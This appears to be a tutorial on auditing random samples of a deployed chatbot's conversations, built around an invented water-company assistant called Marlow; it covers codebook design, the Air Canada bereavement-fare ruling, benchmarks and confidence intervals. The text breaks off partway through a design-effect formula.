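# Auditing random samples of a deployed chatbot's outputs for persona, scope and epistemic quality

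## What a sample audit is and what it can answer

A sample audit of a chatbot is a review of randomly selected conversations that real users have already had with it. The operator, the organisation that runs the chatbot, draws the conversations from its records, and reviewers score them against written criteria. The audit yields an estimate of the violation rate, which is the share of conversations, or of single replies, that break a given criterion.

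Operators need sample audits because a chatbot that departs from its instructions mostly keeps working as before. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited a career-reflection chatbot and point out that a running system gives no signal when the chatbot breaks a rule about manner, such as an instruction to be warm without flattering. Someone has to read the transcripts to find these breaches.

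### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A deployed chatbot is built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The same model can serve an airline, a school or a bank. The operator adapts it to the job largely through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. Many operators also add a store of documents, from which software fetches passages relevant to the user's question, and tools, such as a lookup in a customer's account. The operator's servers keep logs of the conversations. Each message in a conversation, whether from the user or the chatbot, is called a turn.

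A customer-support agent from the company T-Tech has all of these parts. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which was built to answer questions about a referral programme in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. Its model is a version of Qwen3.6-27B that the team trained further. The agent has service instructions, a knowledge base of 12 files, and seven tools that can read customer records and search the files but cannot change anything.

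A fault can start in any of these parts. If the agent misstates when a bonus will arrive, the model may have ignored the right passage, or an editor may have left an old deadline in the file. The audit starts with the reply, which is all the customer sees, and leaves the search for the cause until later. It also matters little whether a language model wrote the reply. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes a chatbot on the official portal of the Mexican state of Tlaxcala that answered about 89% of requests from fixed templates and had a model write the rest. Either kind of reply can give a citizen the wrong fee, so an audit of the service has to sample both.

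### Character, scope and truth

Suppose a fictional water company has an assistant called Marlow that handles 40,000 conversations a month. Its system prompt gives it that name and a courteous manner, and limits it to the company's services. A reviewer can check any one of its conversations for persona, scope and epistemic quality.

Persona consistency means keeping the assigned identity, role and manner within and across conversations. Marlow fails if it introduces itself as Marlow and signs off four turns later as "Alex".

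Scope adherence means doing the tasks the operator intended and declining or redirecting the rest. Marlow fails if it drafts a customer's complaint to a landlord about the rent. It also fails if it declines to explain a charge on a water bill, which is called over-refusal. Out-of-scope requests are common and need not be malicious. Cruz Degante reports that 12.63% of 380 real exchanges with the Tlaxcala chatbot concerned federal or municipal services over which the state has no jurisdiction.

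Epistemic quality covers whether a reply is accurate, whether evidence supports it, and whether the confidence it expresses matches the chance that it is right. Suppose the company's repair notice estimates that the water will be back by six, and Marlow tells a customer it will definitely be back by then. That reply is overconfident even if the water does come back by six.

What counts as a failure depends on the chatbot's job. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that refusing to answer a direct question may be poor service from a customer-support bot but good service from a tutoring bot instructed not to give answers away. It advises auditors to look for the makers' intentions in the documentation, or in the system prompt if they can get it. Auditors therefore derive criteria from the prompt, each written as a question that a reviewer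 can answer about a turn or a conversation.

A reply can easily do well on one property and badly on another. Marlow might solve a child's algebra homework correctly and politely, even though homework is well outside its job. It might explain a bill accurately but rudely. An operator should worry most about a reply in the right voice, on the right subject, that gives a wrong deadline, because neither the customer nor a quick reader has any reason to question it.

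A tribunal in British Columbia considered a real reply of that kind. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied well within the 90 days, but then learned from airline employees that Air Canada did not allow retroactive applications.

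In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument that it could not be liable for information from a chatbot, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

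The chatbot's reply failed on epistemic quality because it was false, carried no hedge and contradicted the airline's own page. It linked to that page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. An auditor would do well to score replies the same way, on what they state, whatever they link to. The reply appears to pass on persona and scope, since nothing in the quoted text departs from the role of an airline's assistant and a question about fares is clearly in scope. That verdict rests on inference, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was and the decision mentions no system prompt.

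### From one bad reply to a rate

The Moffatt case establishes that the chatbot gave a false answer once, but not how many other customers received it. Complaints are a bad guide to that number, because customers who believe a wrong deadline have no reason to complain until it causes them a problem, and some never find out it was wrong.

A random sample avoids this problem. In its simplest form, every conversation in the log has the same chance of selection, regardless of its content or outcome, so faulty conversations tend to appear in the sample in about the same proportion as in the log. The sample's violation rate will differ somewhat from the log's by chance, but a larger sample reduces the likely difference. With Marlow's traffic, each percentage point in the violation rate represents 400 conversations a month.

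The denominator of a violation rate needs as much care as the numerator. Suppose 100 conversations contain 500 chatbot turns, and five of those turns, each in a different conversation, state something false. The violation rate is 5% of conversations and 1% of turns. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "1%" may take it for the share of customers who received wrong information.

Real figures also depend on whether the audit counts people or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of the users active in a given week but in 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference. These are rates of a kind of conversation, not of faults, but the arithmetic is the same.

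The definition of a fault matters at least as much. Stoianov and colleagues report several widely differing error rates for the same product, T-Tech's support agent.

| What counted as a fault | Who scored it | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | Human assessors | 722 conversation segments from a live trial | 0.7% |
| At least one error of any weight in the advice | Human assessors | The agent's reviewed interactions in the same trial | 9.3% |
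| An error of any weight in the advice | Human assessors | 13,615 consultations reviewed after launch | 12.07% |
| An unsupported or distorted claim, or a broken response rule | A language model | The agent's text answers in a test on 500 past conversations | 8.6% |

For the trial reviews, Stoianov and colleagues drew the samples at random, without regard to outcome or suspected error. They mixed the conversations of different bots together and hid from the assessors which bot had written what, which makes the reviews a sample audit in the full sense. The critical-error rate was 0.7%, a respectable result against the company's limit of 5%. The later figure of 12.07%, from after launch, covers errors of every size, so the two figures do not show that the agent became seventeen times worse. Stoianov and colleagues warn against reading the later figure as a critical-error rate, and they add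 that the traffic and the review samples may have differed between the periods.

The 8.6% comes from 500 past conversations that the company's older bot had failed to close and a human operator had to take over. These were probably harder than the average request, so they are useful for choosing between models but a poor basis for describing what an average customer experiences.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and live monitoring

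A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so it can show whether one model, or one version of a prompt, does better than another under equal conditions. Its score is less reliable as a forecast of live behaviour. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, without the variety of real use, and that a system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) add that hand-written and synthetic test prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that a model may recognise them as tests. Nepal and colleagues note that benchmarks of instruction-following also leave out rules about manner,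 because no program can score them automatically.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developers. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says testers may learn what the model is not supposed to do and then try one strategy after another until it does it. Red-teaming can show whether a failure is possible and what it takes to cause it. The number of failures depends on how skilled and persistent the testers are, so it cannot be used as the failure rate for ordinary users.

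The same holds for any test whose makers deliberately picked hard cases. In October 2025, OpenAI's then new version of GPT-5 behaved as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The result therefore does not show that 8% of such conversations in ChatGPT went badly.

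Live monitoring here means automatic checks on all traffic as it passes. (Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement of a system in operation, which would include sample audits.) WitnessAI sells live monitoring software, and its *How to monitor an AI chatbot live for hallucinations* (2026) describes filters that inspect the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply before the reply reaches the user. The filters then let the reply through, attach a warning, block it or route it elsewhere. An audit can't do this, because auditors read conversations after they have happened.

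Running a filter on every conversation avoids sampling error, but the filter's mistakes can still distort the measured rate. Suppose 10 conversations in 10,000 contain a fault, and a filter catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It will flag about 110 conversations, making the fault appear eleven times as common as it is. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in its own detection of rare conversations and compares it to medical screening, where even a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. An operator needs careful labels on a random sample of its traffic, including conversations the filter passed, to find out how often the filter errs on that traffic.

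Of these checks, only the random sample estimates how often ordinary users encounter a fault, but it is poor at finding rare ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 50,000, a sample of a few hundred will almost certainly miss it, and red-teaming has a far better chance of finding it. OpenAI says it runs difficult structured tests alongside its measurements of real use because the relevant conversations are rare.

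The other condition is access to the logs. Sheahan and Carroll note that developers can sample their own production data to see how often different failures occur, while outside evaluators generally cannot, because the conversations are private. They tested a public collection of volunteered ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. They had newer models regenerate the last reply and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in private traffic. For three recent OpenAI models, the predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and by much more for failures involving tool use. That error may be tolerable for someone who wants to know whether a fault is common or rare across a general-purpose product. The method would be little use to Marlow's operator, whose system prompt and customers appear in no public collection, and who has the real conversations on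 its own servers.

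## Turning the system prompt into criteria

An auditor needs the exact system prompt the model received during the review period. The copy in a design document may differ, because operators edit prompts while a chatbot is running, and software may fill in parts, such as the date, at the start of each conversation. The auditor should ask for every version and the dates it ran, and score each conversation against the version that was live at the time.

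The team behind the career-reflection chatbot rewrote its prompt between two studies, so Nepal and colleagues had to work with two versions. The first prompt told the chatbot to end each session by summarising the participant's reflections, while the second told it to have participants summarise the main themes themselves. An auditor who had only the second prompt would have marked the chatbot's closing summaries in the first study as faults, even though the first prompt required them.

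### Splitting the prompt into single rules

Marlow's invented system prompt contains five instructions about behaviour:

> Answer in at most three sentences. Be warm but do not flatter. Help only with bills, meters, leaks and supply. If you are unsure, say so and give the phone line. Never claim to be human.

Three of the five instructions contain two rules each, which makes eight rules in total. A curt reply breaks the first half of "be warm but do not flatter" and a gushing reply breaks the second, so a reviewer with one question for both could not record which half failed. "Help only with" requires Marlow to do the work it lists and to decline other work. The instruction about being unsure requires Marlow to admit that it is unsure and to give a phone number.

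A language model can draft this split. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had a model turn the prompts of two simulated human-resources tools into candidate yes/no questions, and subject experts checked each one. Splitting also helps later if the operator uses model judges, which are language models that score outputs against the criteria. Small judges in Shergadwala's tests usually repeated their own verdicts more than 98% of the time, but did so only 88.6% of the time on a question that bundled several checks.

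### Countable rules and manner rules

The auditor then marks each rule as countable or manner. Anyone can tell from the output whether a countable rule, such as a length limit, was followed. A manner rule describes how to behave, and scoring it takes judgement. Shergadwala makes roughly the same distinction between objective and subjective instructions, as does *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) between hard and soft constraints.

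The mark determines how to score the rule. A short program can count the sentences in all 40,000 of Marlow's monthly conversations at almost no cost and give the same answer every time. A model judge is a poor substitute. Shergadwala repeatedly asked model judges whether a text kept within 200 words. They nearly always repeated the same verdict, but on average a judge's most common word count appeared in only about 19% of its runs, so the verdict did not rest on a real count. Warmth can't be counted this way, so scoring it requires a reader.

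Scope rules are hard to classify as objective or subjective. No simple program can tell whether a question about a blocked drain concerns "supply", but once the auditor and the operator have settled the point, two careful readers should give the same answer. Shergadwala classes checks that need reading comprehension but have a true answer as objective. Marlow's codebook does the same and marks them as countable by a reader.

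### What instruction-following benchmarks measure

For a long time, published test scores mostly covered countable rules, so they could not settle how well a model obeys its whole system prompt. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark IFEval, which has 541 test prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. They left out instructions whose standard is unclear, such as "write with a funny tone", because human evaluation was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and a model acting as judge might be wrong. GPT-4 at that time followed every instruction in 76.89% of the prompts.

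Recent papers still tend to test rules that can be checked objectively. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) measures "system-prompt adherence" with five rules: write in capitals, use no commas, end with a fixed phrase, answer in exactly three bullets, and wrap the reply in quotation marks. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, favours requests whose fulfilment does not depend on subjective standards of quality. *SEQUOR* (2026), which tests rules over many turns, treats a rule as non-subjective only if, in at least 70% of the contexts tried, three model judges all agree on whether a reply followed it. These choices suit a benchmark, which has to give consistent results, but they also mean that a high score may be no evidence that a chatbot can be warm without flattering.

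Work from 2025 and 2026 has begun to cover the rest. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses dialogues and yes/no criteria that experts wrote by hand. Of its 1,645 dialogues, 507 test whether a model follows its system prompt. These average about 11 turns and 10 criteria each, and the criteria cover matters such as style and safety. A model judge scores the last reply, which passes only if it meets every criterion. In late 2025, GPT-5 passed about 73% of these dialogues and Claude 4 Sonnet about 54%. Llama 4 Maverick, which averaged 89.9% on IFEval, passed 42.4%.

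That last gap is at best a rough measure of how badly models handle manner. He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, and their all-or-nothing scoring turns small failure rates on individual criteria into a large overall one. A model that meets each of ten independent criteria 97% of the time will meet all ten in only 74% of dialogues, so an audit should report each criterion separately.

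*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds of rule separately. Half of the benchmark has countable format rules checked by programs. The other half has 1,471 tasks with criteria on such things as tone, persona and audience, most of them scored by model judges. Of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the countable half, where it satisfied every rule in 48.4% of tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the other half. Replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected the ranking. That is tolerable for choosing between models, but 9 points is a large difference for an auditor, who needs the rate itself.

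*SpecEval* (2025) has the design closest to an audit codebook. It tests developers' models against the developers' own published guidelines, one statement at a time. Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. Each judge receives the statement with examples of following it and breaking it, a format that is just as useful to a human reviewer.

### Marlow's codebook

Each rule becomes a criterion in the codebook, the document the reviewers work from. For each criterion, the codebook gives a passing, a failing and a borderline example, a decision rule for the borderline case, and an explanation of when the reviewer should enter "does not apply". In this invented codebook, "yes" always means a pass, which helps tired reviewers avoid some mistakes.

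| Question | Kind | Passes | Fails | Borderline case and decision rule | Does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply have at most three sentences? | Countable, by program | Three sentences on reading a meter | Five sentences on the same | "Hello!" plus three sentences passes; greetings do not count | Fixed notices that other software adds |
| Is the reply courteous and attentive to what the customer has said? | Manner | "Sorry about your kitchen. Here is how to report the leak." | Ignores the flooded kitchen and recites a procedure | A plain, polite answer to a plain question passes; warmth needs no special phrase | Fixed notices |
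| Is the reply free of praise for the customer? | Manner | "Thanks, that reading helps." | "What a brilliant question!" | "Great, I have your reading" passes; praise must be about the person or what they did | Fixed notices |
| Does Marlow refrain from work outside the four subjects? | Countable, by reader | Declines to write to a landlord about rent | Writes the letter | Explaining how to shut the stopcock passes; stopping a leak is part of "leaks" | The customer asks for nothing outside them |
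| Does Marlow help with a request inside the four subjects? | Countable, by reader | Explains a charge on a bill | Declines to explain it | Asking for an account number first passes if the answer depends on it | The customer asks for nothing inside them |
| If the company's documents and records leave the answer open, does the reply say so? | Manner | "I'm not sure when the water will be back." | "It will be back by six", from an estimate | "It should be back by six" fails; the customer must learn that the time is uncertain | The documents or records settle the answer |
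| If the reply admits doubt, does it give the phone line? | Countable, by program once a reader has found the doubt | Gives the number | Admits doubt and stops | "Please call us" fails without the number | The reply admits no doubt |
| Does the reply avoid any claim to be human? | Countable, by reader | "I'm an automated assistant." | "Yes, I'm a real person." | "I've worked here for years" fails; an implied claim counts | Never |

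The operator could reasonably have ruled the other way on some of these borderline cases, but each ruling needs to be made before anyone scores the sample, because it can change the result a lot. Nepal and colleagues counted brief openers such as "Great" as validation of the participant, and these made up about 40% of the validation codes in the sample that two people coded. A narrower rule would have produced a much lower rate of validation from the same transcripts.

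Even rules that a program can check require a decision about what counts as compliance. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has obeyed, but a program that checks for the exact characters will mark a failure. They added a looser score that also accepts a reply if it passes after the program strips the formatting or removes the first or last line, and GPT-4's result rose from 76.89% to 79.30%. The looser score may also wrongly pass a reply that is too long, because removing a line can bring it under the limit.

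The question about doubt took the most rewriting. The system prompt tells the chatbot to "say so when unsure", but reviewers can't see whether it was unsure. Under the codebook, they instead check whether the company's documents and records answer the user's question. Substitutions like this are often necessary, but they change what the audit measures, so the codebook should state them.

Rewriting the prompt itself is a separate job. Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per reply. They promise only that someone will notice when a model breaks the new rule, not that the model will obey it better. If Marlow's operator wants this limit, it belongs in the next prompt and in that prompt's codebook. Scoring this month's replies against it would be unfair because the model never received it.

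### Yes or no, reply or conversation

Most of the studies above use yes/no codes, and Shergadwala excluded 1-to-5 ratings as ambiguous. Yes/no codes convert directly into a violation rate. With a scale, someone still has to decide whether a 3 is a violation, and if reviewers decide this privately, the average score won't show how they decided. Adding a middle option doesn't remove the difficulty. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of model judges, uses "yes", "partial" and "no", and reports that borderline "partial" cases are hard to tell from the other two even after human checking.

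A scale suits a property that comes in degrees. Nepal and colleagues rated how certain each participant sounded from 1 to 5, and defined the points by wording. A 1 was mostly hedging, a 3 was a commitment with an explicit qualifier, and a 5 was an unqualified statement of intent. Coders rated the words rather than their impression of the person, and 99% of their paired ratings fell within one point of each other. A similar scale could record how confident each of Marlow's replies sounds. The severity of a fault is better recorded in a separate field, so that trivial and serious breaches both count as breaches but remain distinguishable.

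The unit of scoring depends on the rule. An auditor can score length, praise and claims to be human in each reply and combine the scores afterwards, for example by failing a conversation if any reply in it fails. A single verdict on the whole conversation would not show which replies failed or how many. Other rules can only be judged over a whole conversation. The second career-reflection prompt, for example, told the chatbot to summarise "occasionally" and not to "automatically validate everything the user says". One summary or compliment doesn't break these rules, so the codebook has to define how many are too many.

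Reviewers also need context. Nepal et al. showed coders each turn with the two turns before it. That is probably enough to judge praise or length, but a reviewer checking whether Marlow contradicted itself has to read the conversation from the beginning. Xu et al. and He et al. score only the final reply of each dialogue, which keeps a benchmark manageable. An audit that did the same would miss a false deadline in the second turn of a long conversation.

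### Where the prompt gives no clear answer

The rules in a system prompt can conflict. A customer with a burst pipe may need to know how to shut off the water, whom to call and whether the company will reduce the bill, and three sentences may not be enough to cover all of that. Benchmark designers remove such cases, but nobody does this for a deployed prompt. Zhou and colleagues filtered out illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy every rule in it at least once in eight attempts. Conflicts can also be less obvious. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that giving a model a persona interfered mainly with the countable rules that compete with the content of the role.

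Before scoring, the auditor should ask the operator which rule takes precedence. If the operator prefers a complete answer to a short one in an emergency, the codebook can allow a fourth sentence that gives safety information. If the operator has no view, reviewers can mark the breach and add a "conflict" flag, so the report can give the breach rate with and without those cases.

Customers' requests can also conflict with the system prompt. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tests models with such requests, including some that plead a personal excuse or urgency. In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) had an auditing model play the user and look for violations of 65 standing instructions that people had written for their own chatbots and posted on Reddit. One instruction called for concise replies, but GPT-5 Chat wrote three paragraphs when the auditing model requested them.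 Clark and colleagues leave open whether that is a fault. Following the latest request seems fine to me for a personal assistant, but Marlow's limit was set by the operator, so only the operator can say whether a customer may exceed it.

Other rules apply only sometimes. Shergadwala left out "if X, do Y" instructions because a judge who sees no Y cannot tell whether the model ignored the rule or X was false. An audit of Marlow cannot leave them out, because its rule about doubt is one of its most important. Reviewers should therefore get the documents and account records as they stood at the time of the reply, and decide first whether the condition held. If it did not, they code the reply "does not apply", which excludes it from the denominator. If 20 of 200 replies should have admitted doubt and 10 did, the violation rate is 50% among the replies to which the rule applied, but only 5% if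 reviewers pass the other 180 by default.

The prompt leaves many situations unaddressed. Marlow's, for example, has no instruction for a customer who writes in Polish or mentions being unable to afford food. A reviewer who fails a reply for breaking a rule that isn't in the prompt is judging it by their own preferences. Such cases should go on a list for whoever maintains the prompt. None of Marlow's five instructions requires accuracy either, but no operator could use that to defend a false deadline, so the codebook needs accuracy criteria that don't come from the prompt.

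The prompt can also be wrong. If the phone number in Marlow's prompt is out of date, a reply that admits doubt and gives that number follows its instructions perfectly but leaves the customer with a number that doesn't work. Nepal and colleagues found a subtler problem. The script directed the chatbot to get a decision from participants, and it pressed them persistently. The people it pressed most ended up with more doubt about their careers, though the study could not prove that the pressing caused it.

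Reviewers therefore need two separate fields, one for whether the reply followed the prompt and one for whether it served the customer acceptably. The operator checks the model or the wording of the rule when a reply broke the prompt, but checks the instruction itself when a reply followed a bad prompt, because a more obedient model would make that problem worse. A reply can also break the prompt and serve the customer well, as when Marlow adds a fourth sentence to warn that water is near an electrical socket. If many breaches are like that, the rule probably needs an exception.

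### Piloting the codebook

A codebook that looks clear to its author may be unclear to others. In *Offscript*, two experts independently judged whether the flagged conversations violated the instructions. Both saw a violation in 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%. Some of that disagreement must come from the instructions, which their writers never meant for scoring. One instruction required Australian spelling, but the auditing model had explicitly requested American spelling. Clark and colleagues call the result technically a violation but not a genuine concern for users, and a decision rule should settle such cases in advance.

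The remedy is a pilot like the one in the career-reflection study, where two coders scored the same 40 turns, compared their answers and revised the codebook where they had disagreed. They then independently scored a fresh set of 100 chatbot turns and 100 participant turns. They needed a fresh set because agreement on the first 40 would have shown mainly that they remembered their discussion. Their hardest distinction was between challenging a participant and following up on a worry. They decided that a challenge must introduce a doubt the participant had not raised.

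Marlow's auditor can take pilot conversations from an earlier month, when the chatbot ran on the same prompt, and deliberately pick difficult ones, such as refusals, angry customers and long conversations, because the pilot does not estimate any rate. If reviewers keep disagreeing about a criterion after two or three revisions, the rule may be too vague for anyone to score, and the operator should know that before paying for the full audit.

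The auditor then finalizes and dates the codebook before opening the real sample. Someone who revises the definition of flattery after seeing the results can push the rate up or down, perhaps without meaning to. New kinds of case will still turn up, and the auditor should record each ruling and its date in the codebook, apply it to the whole sample, including conversations already scored, and report the change alongside the result.

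## Drawing the sample

Marlow's auditor now has a dated codebook and a log of the invented assistant's 40,000 conversations from one month. The auditor next chooses 400 conversations so that their violation rate is a fair estimate of the rate in the whole log.

### The sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list of logged conversations from which the auditor draws the sample. Conversations missing from the list can't be selected, so the results describe only the conversations on it.

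Listing the conversations can take some work, because many systems log individual messages. *Yes, you can copy our eval setup* (Schäfer, 2026) describes the documentation chatbot of Langfuse, which makes logging and testing software for language models. The chatbot's log has one record per user message, with a session number shared by all records from the same conversation and a user number that identifies returning users. An auditor can group these records by session, but still has to decide whether a customer who returns to the same chat window after lunch has started a new conversation. The auditor should remove staff tests and sessions in which the customer wrote nothing, and note how many there were.

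A full month suits Marlow because questions to a water company follow the billing cycle, and a quiet week might contain hardly any about bills. If the operator changed the system prompt during the month, the auditor can sample the outputs from each version separately.

Filters also need care. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) drew 60 conversations from a log of 59,316 between human sales agents and customers. It required at least five customer messages if the customer had converted (roughly, made a purchase) and at least eight if not. Those minimums made sense for a study of whether quality scores predict sales, but in an audit of Marlow they would exclude every conversation in which a customer asked one question, got a false answer and left satisfied.

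The sampling frame should include conversations in Polish even if no reviewer reads Polish. The operator can find a reviewer who does, or pay for translations, although a translation may hide problems of tone. If the operator does neither, the report should state that the rate covers only English conversations.

Some customers will have deleted their chats or opted out of having staff review them. The auditor has to leave those conversations out, but should ask how many there were. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) bound the effect of unread outputs by assuming first that all of them are wrong and then that all are right. Suppose 5% of conversations are missing and 3% of the rest contain a violation. The rate for all conversations is then between 2.85% and 7.85%. Neither extreme is likely, but customers who delete a chat may have had an unusual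 one, so the auditor shouldn't assume that the missing conversations resemble the others.

### Removing personal details

Water customers type their names, addresses and account numbers into the chat, and sometimes mention an illness or a debt. Reviewers rarely need to know who the customer is. It is safer to draw the sample first and de-identify only the 400 selected conversations, because this avoids making a second copy of everyone's messages.

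De-identification works best with consistent stand-ins. If "Customer A" and "Customer B" replace two names throughout a conversation, a reviewer can still tell whether Marlow confused a tenant with a landlord. Amounts and dates should usually stay, since reviewers need them to check a bill. A code can link the conversation to the matching account record, as long as the operator keeps the key from reviewers. Some checks require details that de-identification would remove. For example, a reviewer who checks a reply about a burst pipe against the repair notices needs to know the street. The operator can give that detail only to the reviewer who needs it.

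Redaction software also makes mistakes. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tests redaction for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide on charges without seeing a suspect's race. A human reviewer checked sampled documents before and after redaction for names, race or ethnicity, physical descriptions and locations. Physical descriptions and locations are easy to overlook, but they can identify a person even after the name is removed. One person could check a few dozen of Marlow's redacted conversations the same way before the other reviewers open the rest.

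### Whole conversations or single turns

Drawing single chatbot turns from the log instead of conversations would weight the sample toward long conversations, because one with 20 chatbot turns would have ten times as many chances of selection as one with two. Reviewers would also still have to read many of the earlier turns.

For Marlow, it is better to draw whole conversations and have reviewers score every reply. This gives the violation rate per conversation and per turn.

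The share of prompts that produce a harmful response cannot be calculated from the share of responses that are harmful, or the reverse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a figure Anthropic published for Claude 2, its 2023 model. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, even though responses are what users receive.

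A program numbers the conversations and picks 400 at random, without repeats. The auditor records the program's seed, the number that starts its random sequence, so that someone else can reproduce the draw. If a selected conversation is unreadable, the auditor replaces it with the next one in the random order and notes the reason. Reviewers should never choose the replacement, because they would be tempted to swap a tedious conversation for an easy one.

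### How precise 400 conversations are

Suppose the reviewers find scope failures in 12 of the 400 conversations. The violation rate is 3.0%, which would mean 1,200 conversations with scope failures that month. A different random 400 might easily have contained 9 failures or 15, so the report needs a range for the rate as well.

If the auditor repeated the draw many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the log's true rate. The textbook method, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the sample size. For Marlow this gives 1.3% to 4.7%.

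The Wald interval performs badly when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, and most violation rates in an audit are close to 0%. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting failures in text from language models, gives the example of 180 cases out of 180 with the same result. The Wald interval then runs from 100% to 100%, as if no other result were possible, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%.

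The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed one. Its formula is:

> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the first two terms add up to 0.0348, the part after the ± is 0.0174, and the divisor is 1.0096. The interval is therefore 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 700 to 2,100 of Marlow's monthly conversations. It extends further above 3.0% than below it. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for testing language models, explains that the interval is not centred on the observed rate, which helps keep it from shrinking to zero width or extending below zero.

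You can check the result by hand with a simplified version described in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). This version adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. For Marlow that means 14 failures in 404 conversations, which also gives 1.7% to 5.2%.

A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. The auditor has to review about four times as many conversations to halve its width.

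| Conversations reviewed | Failures | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Marlow's monthly conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 1.0% to 8.5% | about 400 to 3,400 |
| 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% | about 700 to 2,100 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 3.0% | 2.3% to 4.0% | about 900 to 1,600 |

With a sample of 100 outputs, an auditor can hardly tell a minor problem from a serious one. Increasing the sample from 400 to 1,600 is harder to justify than increasing it from 100 to 400, unless the operator is making a decision that depends on whether the problem occurs in 2% or 5% of outputs.

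The size of the log hardly affects the interval as long as the sample is a small part of the log. A sample of 400 from four million conversations would give almost the same interval. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which conversations are drawn. If the reviewers missed half the failures, the true rate could be far outside it.

### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose Marlow claims to be human in none of the 400 conversations. The true rate may still be above zero. If a fraction p of all conversations contained such a claim, the chance of drawing 400 without one would be (1 − p)^400. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/400, or 0.75%.

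This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after no failures in n cases. Marlow could still be claiming to be human in as many as 300 conversations a month. The Wilson interval for the same result goes up to 0.95% because it is two-sided and allows only about half as much risk of error at the upper end. Either limit is fine if the report names the method, but reporting "no violations found" without a limit is misleading.

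The same calculation gives the number of conversations an auditor needs to read to find a rare fault. According to Kaur, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations requires 29,956 independent trials. That is about three-quarters of Marlow's monthly traffic, and reading it at two minutes per conversation would take about 1,000 hours. If the audit covers only this month's log, and exactly four of its 40,000 conversations contain the fault, about 21,000 would be enough, because each fault-free conversation the reviewer reads raises the chance that the next one contains the fault. An operator worried about such a fault should look for it with targeted searches and red-teaming, especially if its traffic is large enough for the fault to reach many people.

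### Several turns from one conversation

Some audits score a few turns from each selected conversation and treat every turn as independent evidence. This makes the result look more precise than it is. If Marlow misreads a customer's tariff in its second turn, it will probably repeat the mistake in its fourth, so the fourth turn adds little new information.

The standard correction is the design effect:

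> 1 + (m − 1)r

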